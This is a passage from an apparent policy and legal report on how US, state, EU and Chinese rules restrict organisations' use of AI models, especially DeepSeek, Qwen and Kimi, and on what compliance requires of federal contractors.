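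Commerce cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce did not rely on 4E091, the export category for model weights.

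Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Commerce's later rule on overseas computing faces the same difficulty. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to, for example, a Canadian hospital and a Chinese spy agency. However, the two models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

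A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions that month.

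OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages after the White House asked it to delay a broad launch, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such limits would undermine the country's strategy for staying ahead of China. Other executives and investors told Axios they would accept regulation but wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

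Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. No ruling appears to have been published. The return of Fable 5 may have left the court with little to decide, in which case it remains unsettled whether Commerce can control access to a model by letter.

### What a user can lose

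The June letter was addressed to one company, but it cut off users in every country within hours or days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied states had no warning and no contractual remedy. Customers weren't party to the letter and couldn't read it. Access to Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, so even a customer with a good legal case probably would not have won it before then.

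A similar letter to the developer of GLM-5.2 would not have disrupted a Toronto company running the model on its own machines. An American open-weight model would have given the same protection.

But a government can also forbid people to use a file they already have, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The installed copies were static and Anthropic couldn't reach them, so they would have kept working after 3 March. The Pentagon still ordered them removed within 180 days. The October order puts civilian agencies that run DeepSeek's weights in the same position, and the word "use" in the ICTS rules could support a similar ban on private companies.

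Such a ban works more slowly than a letter to a developer, because the government has to tell the users, who can then object and look for a replacement. The ban also does not directly bind users outside the country, whereas the June letter affected them through Anthropic. For an organisation that obeys the law, keeping a copy of a model protects against losing it overnight, but not against a government ban on using it.

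## Which models organisations in the United States may use

In November 2026, no federal rule banned private companies in general from using Chinese models, so an American retailer could run DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen in its own business. A Treasury official could not use DeepSeek at all. A software company working for both could use DeepSeek for the retailer but had to keep it out of its Treasury work. For some users, the rules also depend on how they access the model.

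The table shows the rules on Chinese models as of 30 November 2026. Few of these questions arise for American models, except Anthropic's, which contractors may not use in Pentagon work.

| User | Developer's own app or API | American host | Self-hosted weights | Inside a vendor's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agency | Not DeepSeek; the agency decides on others | Same | Same | Not if the product runs DeepSeek; the agency decides on others |
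| War Department or intelligence agency | Not DeepSeek; check other developers against the defence act and the military-company list | Same | Same | Same; from 30 June 2027 the Pentagon's ban on listed companies extends to indirect purchases |
| Contractor, on federal work | Not DeepSeek; others if the contract allows | Same | Same | Same |
| Contractor, on other work | As for a private firm | As for a private firm | As for a private firm | As for a private firm |
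| State body in New York or Virginia | Not DeepSeek on state devices or networks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| State body in Texas | Not DeepSeek or other developers on the state's list | Probably the same | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| Private firm | Yes, within limits on personal and technical data | Yes, with fewer limits | Yes | Yes, but the data limits depend on who hosts the model |

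### Federal civilian agencies

The main rule for these agencies is the Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, the civilian FASCSA order against DeepSeek. ExecutiveGov (2026) and MeriTalk report that Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it on 24 July 2026, while CyberScoop dates his letter to 26 June. The July date has more support, but both could be right. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) describes 24 July as the "original release date" on the order's cover, and Mullin may have signed the letter four weeks earlier. The signed order is in docket DHS-2026-0628, according to IBTimes UK. The public first saw it on 19 October, when the department filed a notice that the Federal Register published the next day.

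Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' systems. Users must give personal details to open an account, and DeepSeek may also track them by the characteristics of their devices. Anything an official types could end up with the Chinese government, which could combine it with public information to learn about American officials or programmes. EconoTimes notes that the department did not claim that any of this had happened to federal data. MeriTalk reports that the department also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. That warning would apply to self-hosted weights too, as it would to every other language model.

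The order covers civilian executive-branch agencies, such as the Treasury, State and Justice departments, but not their national security systems or their systems for compartmented intelligence. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase whose meaning is uncertain, as an earlier section discussed. Both duties applied as soon as the department issued the order. A laboratory at the Department of Agriculture that runs DeepSeek's weights on a machine with no internet connection is therefore in breach.

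An agency can ask for an exemption from all or part of the order, or for more time. It must identify the product, give a compelling reason (such as the effect on essential work), and propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, answers in writing.

Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to apply, according to IBTimes UK and ExecutiveGov. Counting from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, nearly four weeks before the public notice. An agency that learned in November that a vendor's help-desk tool ran on DeepSeek would have missed the deadline. CyberScoop instead reports that agencies had to apply 60 days in advance, in which case that agency could still have applied. The other two accounts agree with each other and are probably right.

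Until an agency has removed everything, the department encourages it to watch its network traffic, keep fuller logs and look for unusual activity. CISA has a team to oversee the work and may help agencies that lack the technical staff. The Secretary must review the order within a year and every year after that. On 4 December, the lawyers Howard and Lerman (2026) still described the restrictions as current in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*.

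No equivalent order covers Qwen, Kimi or GLM, so each agency decides for itself, as agencies did with DeepSeek before July. NASA told its staff on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025), and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices.

A more general purchasing rule may keep some Chinese models out of federal agencies anyway. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not slant their answers towards an ideology. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), agencies must write this requirement into new contracts and make a vendor's refusal to correct a fault grounds for termination. CAISI's tests found Chinese Communist Party narratives in answers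 from DeepSeek and Kimi models, so a vendor selling either to an agency would have to explain those results or train the tendency away. The rule applies regardless of a model's nationality, though, so a Chinese model that answered neutrally would pass.

### Defence and intelligence bodies

The Pentagon's technology agency began blocking DeepSeek on its networks on 28 January 2025, eight days after the company announced R1. Congress made the restriction permanent in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which bans AI from DeepSeek and from its owner, High-Flyer. Naming the owner makes the ban harder to avoid, since High-Flyer could otherwise move DeepSeek's engineers into a new company. The ban depends on who developed the model, so it covers DeepSeek's weights even when they run on a Pentagon server.

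FASCSA's division of powers explains better than this act why Homeland Security left the military out of its order. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026) suggests this act was the main reason, but the War Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued orders of their own. Unlike Homeland Security, neither published its order in the Federal Register, according to Crowell & Moring, which says the full text is in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, so a contractor that reads only the Federal Register could miss these orders.

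For other Chinese developers, a military buyer also has to check the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. To list a company, officials must find that it qualifies as a Chinese military company, that it provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports, and that it operates "directly or indirectly" in the United States (DLA Piper, 2026). The last requirement is easy to apply to a firm with an American warehouse, but a developer that only publishes free weights on an American website could argue that it has no operations in the country. The Pentagon could reply that the developer operates there indirectly.

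The list can change quickly. The Pentagon announced an update on 13 February 2026 and then withdrew it. According to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions risks, the official who requested the withdrawal gave no explanation. The current list appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 10 June, and Congress requires a new one every year until the end of 2030.

On 30 June 2027, the ban on buying from listed companies extends to indirect purchases, which could include an American vendor's product that contains a listed developer's model. But Congress exempted components, which federal purchasing law defines as items supplied to the government as part of a larger item. A vendor could argue that a Chinese model inside its document-search tool is a component. The Pentagon could answer that the tool is little more than the model with a search page added. The vendor's argument will be weakest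 for hosted products, because a contract for a service has no obvious larger item for the model to be part of.

Some officials want suppliers to go further than the statute requires. Kharon reports that Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said the department was "intensifying" its analysis of companies that do business with listed firms and urged defence companies to examine those relationships early. Paying for Alibaba's cloud service involves dealing with the company, while running downloaded Qwen weights involves no obvious dealings with it.

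Congress may change these rules in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by late November, but legislators hoped to finish by the end of the year. If they fail, the bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January. The AI dispute described in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) is about selling American chips to China, not about using Chinese models.

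### Federal contractors

The FASCSA clauses in federal contracts bar a contractor from supplying DeepSeek's products to the government or using them while performing the contract. The ban also covers subcontractors' products. According to Legal 500, Homeland Security's order applies to contracts from agencies other than the Pentagon that contain those clauses. The War Department's order applies to defence contracts.

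The clauses don't cover the contractor's other business, so an engineering firm may use DeepSeek to design a shopping centre but not to write a report for the Environmental Protection Agency. Mondaq's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* says the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which works through the same clauses, is limited in the same way, and the government has accepted this in court. Part B of Section 889 is much stricter, because it also covers Huawei equipment in unrelated parts of the business.

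Government and private work are often hard to separate in practice. If the engineering firm uses one search tool for all its files and the tool runs on DeepSeek, an engineer who looks up an old calculation for the agency's report has used DeepSeek to perform the contract. The firm can run a second tool for government work, limit who may use the first, or choose a different model for everyone. Small firms will often find the last option cheapest, and the order then affects private work that it doesn't legally cover.

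Contractors that sell through the General Services Administration (GSA) may have to follow different rules. The GSA's new terms on language models took effect on 19 October 2026. They require contractors and subcontractors to protect government data that a model processes, according to ExecutiveGov. Contractors may not use the data to train language models, to guide advertising or to sell to others.

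These terms govern how data is handled, regardless of where the model was developed. A chat service whose developer may train on users' prompts would break them whether the developer is in Hangzhou or San Francisco. A contractor could comply while running Qwen on its own machines, or while using it through an American host that promises not to keep the data. GSA's stricter draft of March 2026 would have required contractors to use American AI systems. ExecutiveGov's summary of the final terms mentions no such requirement, but a contractor should check its own contract for one before proposing a Chinese model.

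The budget office's rules may also require a vendor that didn't develop the model in its product to disclose what it has added, including fine-tuning, filters and hidden instructions. On 20 October the Pentagon issued standard wording for its buyers to use. The disclosures are meant to show whether a model is neutral, but an agency could hardly assess a vendor's fine-tuning without asking which model the vendor started from.

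A wider ban on Chinese models in federal contracting has support in Congress. In November 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They recommended keeping all Chinese models out of government systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban would stop vendors from replacing DeepSeek with Qwen, as they can now, but the recommendation has no legal force.

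### State governments

States acted on DeepSeek even faster than most federal agencies. Texas was first. Governor Greg Abbott banned it from government devices on 31 January 2025, along with several Chinese social media and share-trading apps. New York followed on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. The law firm Covington compared officials' concerns with those behind the Huawei rules and found the speed of the restrictions remarkable (*U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, Inside Government Contracts, 2025).

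New York bans the DeepSeek app on devices and networks that the state's technology office manages, and Virginia's executive order bans it on state devices and state-run networks. Both governors were reacting to an app that had just become the most downloaded in the country, and their wording suits an app on an official's phone. As with the Senate's DeepSeek bill, it is unclear whether that wording covers a state university that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server.

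Texas added DeepSeek to a list of prohibited technologies that it had started with TikTok, so the state could add other developers without writing a new rule. In January 2026 Abbott extended the list to more Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot. These newer entries name companies instead of one app, so an agency cannot safely assume that it may self-host their weights. Texas agencies therefore have far fewer open-weight models to choose from than Virginia agencies. The state's security plan for prohibited technologies also covers personal phones that employees use for state business.

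These bans do not apply to private companies in the state unless a company accepts similar terms in a state contract. For example, a supermarket chain in Dallas may use Kimi K3 even though the state's health department may not.

### Private firms

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the October order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The Commerce Department could restrict this use under the ICTS rules but had announced no rule doing so by the end of November. Large companies openly use Chinese models. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the House investigators that it had approved and deployed several families of them.

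Garbarino and Moolenaar want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop anyone from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. A power company might then have to remove Qwen from its control room but could keep it in its customer-service department. For now, the limits on private firms come from older rules about data, exports and particular industries.

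#### Personal data

The most important of these is the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025. It restricts deals that give certain foreign companies access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. These include companies headquartered in China and companies at least half owned by Chinese companies.

The rule applies only above a certain number of people, counted over the previous 12 months:

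| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genetic sequences | 100 people |
| Biometric data, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

Companies can pass these numbers without noticing. If a hospital group sends the notes of 50 new patients a day to DeepSeek's API, it passes the health threshold in

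$$\frac{10{,}000}{50} = 200$$

days. Removing the patients' names doesn't help, because the rule counts anonymised and encrypted data too.

Paying a Chinese company for a hosted model is a vendor agreement. Above the threshold, the rule permits such agreements only with security measures that CISA has specified, which are meant to stop the foreign supplier from seeing the data in a usable form. A hosted model has to read a prompt to answer it, so the hospital would have to remove or disguise the sensitive parts first. The rule prohibits the agreement if it involves genetic data above the threshold.

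Self-hosting avoids all this, and using an American host normally does too. The host's ownership matters more than the location of its servers. A data centre in Virginia owned by Alibaba's cloud business still counts as a Chinese company's under the rule. A firm using a vendor's product therefore has to ask where the vendor sends the firm's prompts as well as which model the product uses.

A company that sends fewer records has more freedom under this rule, but a 2024 statute separately bars data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Neither law protects a firm's own secrets, so a manufacturer may lawfully paste its pricing plans into DeepSeek's app, though doing so is unwise.

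#### Technical data

Export law applies even to a single prompt. The government controls technical information about weapons and about many civilian products with military uses, such as some jet-engine parts. Sending it to a computer in another country counts as an export, even if the sender only wants a summary. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into Kimi's app has probably exported it to China, and the government almost never licenses the export of weapons data there.

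Export rules contain an exception that lets companies store encrypted files abroad in some cases, but it doesn't cover having a model work on a drawing. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and the model would need it decrypted. The exception also excludes storage in China.

Using an American model can still create export-control problems. Showing controlled information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so a company has to know who at the American host can read its prompts. It also has to know whether the host ever sends requests to servers abroad. For this kind of data, a Chinese model on the company's own isolated machine can be legally safer than an American chat service, provided only permitted employees can use it. The company should not publish a version fine-tuned on controlled drawings,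 because models can memorise parts of their training data.

#### Regulated industries

Sector regulators have mostly let companies choose their own models and focused on how those companies manage suppliers. In 2023 the federal bank regulators told banks to investigate important suppliers before signing a contract, monitor them afterwards and plan for losing them. A bank running Qwen on its own servers could satisfy an examiner if it had tested the model and prepared a replacement. It would have more trouble defending its use of DeepSeek's API, because it would have to explain how it monitors a company in Hangzhou.

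Federal health privacy law places stricter limits on hospitals. Before a supplier handles patients' records for a hospital, the two must sign a contract that commits the supplier to protect those records. A doctor who pastes identifiable notes into a free chat app is almost certainly doing so without such a contract, whichever country the app comes from. Unlike the Justice Department's rule, this duty applies even when only one patient's records are involved.

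Electricity companies must follow supply-chain risk standards for the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid. They require companies to have a plan for assessing suppliers but don't specifically ban Chinese software. The plan would have to cover an AI model used as an agent to control grid equipment, but not the same model used to draft press releases.

#### Licence terms

A model's licence can restrict organisations that no government rule restricts. EconoTimes notes that DeepSeek released R1 and its code under the MIT licence, so a company can sell a product built on R1 without asking permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, allowed commercial use but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

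Kimi K3's clause on large hosting businesses goes further, and it matters most to cloud companies that sell access to the model. The clause probably doesn't affect a bank that runs K3 for its own staff, because the bank isn't selling access. A software company that offers its customers a K3 assistant would need to check the clause's definition, because selling a product can be hard to distinguish from hosting a model.

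The clause also affects customers indirectly. If Moonshot and a large host had a dispute, or if the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, the host might have to stop offering K3, even though the customer would still have its own right to use the weights. A customer that depends on K3 should therefore ask whether its host has the agreement and when the agreement ends, and should keep its own copy of the weights if its machines could run them.

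## Restrictions in other countries

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 used powers they already had over government computers or personal data. Those measures mainly concern DeepSeek's hosted service and leave ordinary companies free to run its weights. The European Union and China have since proposed broader rules, and China's would restrict exports of its own developers' models.

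### Bans on government devices

On 4 February 2025 Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government systems and phones. The department was worried that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could demand it. That concern doesn't apply to weights an agency runs on its own server, but the word "products" is broad enough to cover them, so the agency would risk breaching the order.

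Four days earlier, Taiwan's digital ministry had told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because it could send information to China. The ministry relied on existing rules that bar public bodies from using products it considers a danger to national security. Those rules depend heavily on whether a product is Chinese, so running DeepSeek's weights on a Taiwanese server probably wouldn't avoid them.

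South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries only blocked access to DeepSeek's service from government computers, according to The Korea Times. The block does not affect a DeepSeek model running on a ministry's own computers.

### Data-protection cases in Italy, Germany and South Korea

Italy's data-protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

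The order is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds organisations that process personal data. If a clinic in Milan enters patients' data into DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek processes that data. If the clinic runs the weights on its own machine, DeepSeek receives nothing and the order doesn't apply. The clinic must still protect its patients' data, as with any other software.

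Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China, because it hadn't shown that the data would be as well protected there as in the EU. She asked the company to fix this or withdraw its app from German stores. It did neither, so on 27 June 2025 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law required the two companies to examine her report but let them decide whether to remove the app. Removing it would not have blocked DeepSeek's website or affected anyone who self-hosts the weights.

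A company can sometimes settle a case like this by changing how it handles data. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, without users' consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025, changed its practices and returned to Korean app stores in late April. The American orders against DeepSeek would be harder to resolve this way because they are based largely on China's power over the company.

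### The EU's proposed powers over suppliers

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that is much closer to American supply-chain law. PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets 'high risk' suppliers* reports that the proposal covers 18 critical sectors and focuses on "non-technical" risks, such as a foreign government using its influence over a supplier to disrupt a service or obtain data. As under the ICTS rules, officials could act without finding a flaw in the product.

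The process would start when the Commission or at least three member states asked for an EU-wide risk assessment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The assessors would identify the most important digital assets in a supply chain and the threats to them. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from their key assets.

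Under the original text, the Commission could also designate a whole country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers controlled by that country as high-risk. Those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Organisations in any critical sector might also have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully.

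These powers could probably apply to an AI model, although officials usually give Huawei as the example. The existing Cybersecurity Act defines an ICT product as an element, or group of elements, of a network or information system. If the revision keeps that definition, a model that helps run a power grid would be hard to exclude. A hosted model would fit the Act's definition of an ICT service, which covers processing information for others.

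Applying the powers to open weights would be harder. Officials would have to identify the model as part of a key asset, which is much easier if the model runs in a grid operator's control software than in a bank's chatbot. They would also have to decide who supplied it. Alibaba developed Qwen, but it sells nothing to a grid operator that downloads the model free from an American website. To cover that case, the EU would need wording as broad as the ICTS rules, which include developers as well as suppliers.

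In the last week of November 2026, EU member states dropped the power to designate countries. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, attributes the decision to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The EU would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment, but officials would have to make separate cases against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

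The revision was not yet law at the beginning of December. Member states had also questioned whether the EU may legislate on this, because national security is their own responsibility. Mondaq notes that an adviser to the EU's highest court recently supported that view in *Elisa Eesti*, a case the court had not yet decided.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is already law and applies to nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever their components come from. Only its reporting duties began in September 2026, which Broadband Breakfast's *EU Cyber Resilience Will Reshape Global Product Security Standards* (2026) gives as the Act's starting date. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties begin on 11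 December 2027.

A German company that sells a warehouse robot running Qwen will have to assess the robot's security risks before selling it, and check that components from other suppliers, including free open-source ones, don't make it insecure. It may not sell the robot with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. It must also keep a list of the robot's main software components and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

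A weights file may not count as a component, because the Act defines software as computer code. But that argument does little to help the company, because the complete robot is clearly a covered product and its risk assessment has to include what the model can make the robot do.

The support period may be the hardest part. If a researcher publishes a sentence that reliably hijacks this version of Qwen, the company can't fix the weights the way it would fix a faulty line of code. It could instead filter the model's inputs, limit what the robot may do, retrain the model or replace it. Alibaba has no duty to help for five years with weights it gave away, and will probably have released several newer generations by then.

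The Act doesn't forbid Chinese components, but authorities investigating a dangerous product must also consider non-technical risks, including the results of EU-wide supply-chain assessments. A finding against Alibaba in such an assessment could therefore count against the German company's robot even if it had passed every technical test.

### China's proposed limits on exporting models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal most relevant to foreign users of open weights concerns large models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

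1. Its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The compute threshold matches the one in the abandoned American category 4E091. No released Chinese model was known to have reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much compute, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But four models had more than 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3.

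The two thresholds give such different results because these models use only a small part of their weights for each token. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion weights but, as its name indicates, uses only 95 billion at a time. With the formula $C \approx 6ND$, its training would reach the compute threshold only after

$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 95 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.75 \times 10^{14}$$

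tokens. That is 175 trillion, nearly five times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. A developer could avoid the size threshold by stopping just below 2 trillion weights, although Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

The top-ten condition is much vaguer. ChinaTalk reports that the rankings could measure worldwide usage or training efficiency as well as performance, so the condition might cover a cheap DeepSeek model just because it is widely used.

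China's proposed rules would also prohibit exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data". According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, these rules would apply even if the data itself stayed in China. A model may be exempt from the licence requirement if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the 2-trillion limit as applying to models trained on important data, but both law firms treat the limit and the use of important data as separate tests.

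The proposal exempts technology in the public domain, so it would not apply to weights that are already public. Developers could get an automatic licence to publish a new covered model, and the Commerce Ministry has promised in its published answers to approve applications more or less on filing. Moonshot could keep publishing its models, but the ministry would know about each one beforehand and would have a procedure it could later tighten. Developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

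The Chinese ministry would treat installing a restricted model on foreign infrastructure as an export and require a licence for it, but would not restrict access through an API or app. A privacy regulator would want the reverse, because the service sends data to China. Italy's order, for example, restricts the service but not the weights.

The restrictions were still a proposal when Akin described them on 20 November, but a registration duty took effect on 16 October. Until the final catalogue applies, companies must register exports of any listed technology in advance, including licences that let foreign organisations use a model's weights. They must also register a transfer of control to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities had the sale reversed, so moving to Singapore doesn't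 necessarily free a developer from Beijing's control.

### Foreign technology in China and the response to the DeepSeek order

China has long restricted foreign technology in its state systems. Operators of critical infrastructure must submit a purchase for review if it could affect national security. In May 2023, after one such review, the internet regulator told operators to stop buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, but published no technical evidence. That December, a state testing centre began listing processors and operating systems it considered safe for government use, all from Chinese companies.

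Chinese law requires developers to register a public chatbot with the regulator if the chatbot could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies that build such a chatbot on someone else's model were to use a registered model. The regulator doesn't appear to have registered any American model, so a Shanghai company offering the public a chatbot built on Llama would have had trouble complying. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

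China objected to the American order against DeepSeek on 20 October 2026, the day after it became public. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "the overstretching of the concept of national security", Boston 25 News reported. The Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm, according to the state newspaper Global Times. Neither ministry announced a specific countermeasure. Their complaint is less persuasive because China has not published its evidence against Micron.

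### Countries that depend on both powers

A country with no leading AI developer can lose access to models through a decision by the American or Chinese government. The American cut-off of June 2026 stopped foreign customers from using two closed models, and China's proposal could delay or stop new open ones. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen.

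Woodward and Rogoyski argue in their August paper that such countries can't realistically train competitive models themselves. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and on current trends a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They recommend that these countries use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, storing the weights themselves and owning enough machines to run it. They estimate that this capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, but describe their figures as orders of magnitude.

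Running a large model takes far less electricity than training one. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large data centres imply up to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 64 chips would draw about 0.1 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, roughly 50 times as much. A single cluster for training the most advanced models draws 25 to 35 times as much as Isambard-AI. Britain could easily run Kimi K3, though serving a whole government would take many such installations.

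Whose permission a country needs also depends on who runs the model. Suppose Kenya invited Alibaba to run the company's largest restricted Qwen model in a Nairobi data centre with American chips. The American rule on overseas computing could restrict renting the chips to Alibaba, and China's proposal would treat the installation as an export. If Kenya's government instead downloaded weights that Alibaba had already published and ran them itself, neither would normally apply.

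Politics may still prevent a country from using both American and Chinese technology. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips, and China's Commerce Ministry has promised easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if Washington also starts deciding which Chinese open models its allies may use, their fallback will depend on the same government that can cut off their closed models.

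Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from one episode, the June cut-off, which lasted less than three weeks for one of the two models. They still expect governments to reuse a power that has worked. Even if they are wrong, storing weights is a sensible precaution, because it costs little compared with training a model and also protects against a company withdrawing its product. Stored weights fall behind newer models, so a country that wants lasting access to the best ones has to negotiate for it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.

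## What compliance requires of downstream users, and what it costs

Before an organisation can obey a rule about AI models, it has to find out which models it uses. The duties are most detailed for federal contractors. For example, a company with 300 employees that analyses water samples for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) might never have dealt with DeepSeek but buy software from 120 vendors, any of which could have put a DeepSeek model in a product.

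### A contractor's duties after the DeepSeek order

The company's duties come from contract clause 52.204-30, printed in full in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023). According to Legal 500, some contracts use the number 52.240-91 instead because the government is merging its separate security clauses.

The company must search SAM.gov for the phrase "FASCSA order" at least once every three months. An agency can also use its solicitation, the document that invites bids, to add orders that aren't on SAM.gov.

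Whether the ban itself applies depends on the date of the contract. Legal 500 tells contractors that they may not use DeepSeek on civilian contracts in future. But under the clause, an order issued after the solicitation applies only once the agency adds it to the contract. If the EPA invited bids in 2025, the company could argue that for now it only has to search and report. This gives it little lasting protection, because the agency can modify the contract to add the order.

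After finding a relevant order, the company makes a reasonable inquiry. As under Section 889, this covers only information the company already has and requires no audit, so the company doesn't have to test its software for signs of DeepSeek or pay a laboratory to compare weights. On a plain reading, that information includes not only purchasing records but also an engineer's email about the model behind a search tool, or a settings file that names the model.

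A company with poor records is less likely to find something it has to report, but ignorance is a limited defence. The False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment, treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The company must also put the clause in its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial products. The subcontract version doesn't require a quarterly search of SAM.gov, so a subcontractor might not hear about a new order unless the company forwards it.

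Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday 2 November 2026 that the company's tool for searching EPA documents runs on DeepSeek. The company has three business days, until Thursday 5 November, to report this to the contracting officer. The report must identify the contract, product, vendor, brand and model number, and include any readily available information about countermeasures. "Model number" here means a manufacturer's part number, which a weights file doesn't have.

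A second report, due ten business days after the first, describes what the company had done to avoid prohibited products and what more it will do. If the company files the first report on 5 November, the second is due on 20 November, because Veterans Day doesn't count as a business day. National Law Review notes that the uncertainty about what counts as "use" also applies to the duty to report.

The company can ask for a waiver if the agency adds the order to its contract. The company must identify the product and explain why it uses it, and the contracting officer can decline to pursue the request. A bidder that needs a waiver is in a weaker position because the agency can choose a competitor that doesn't need one.

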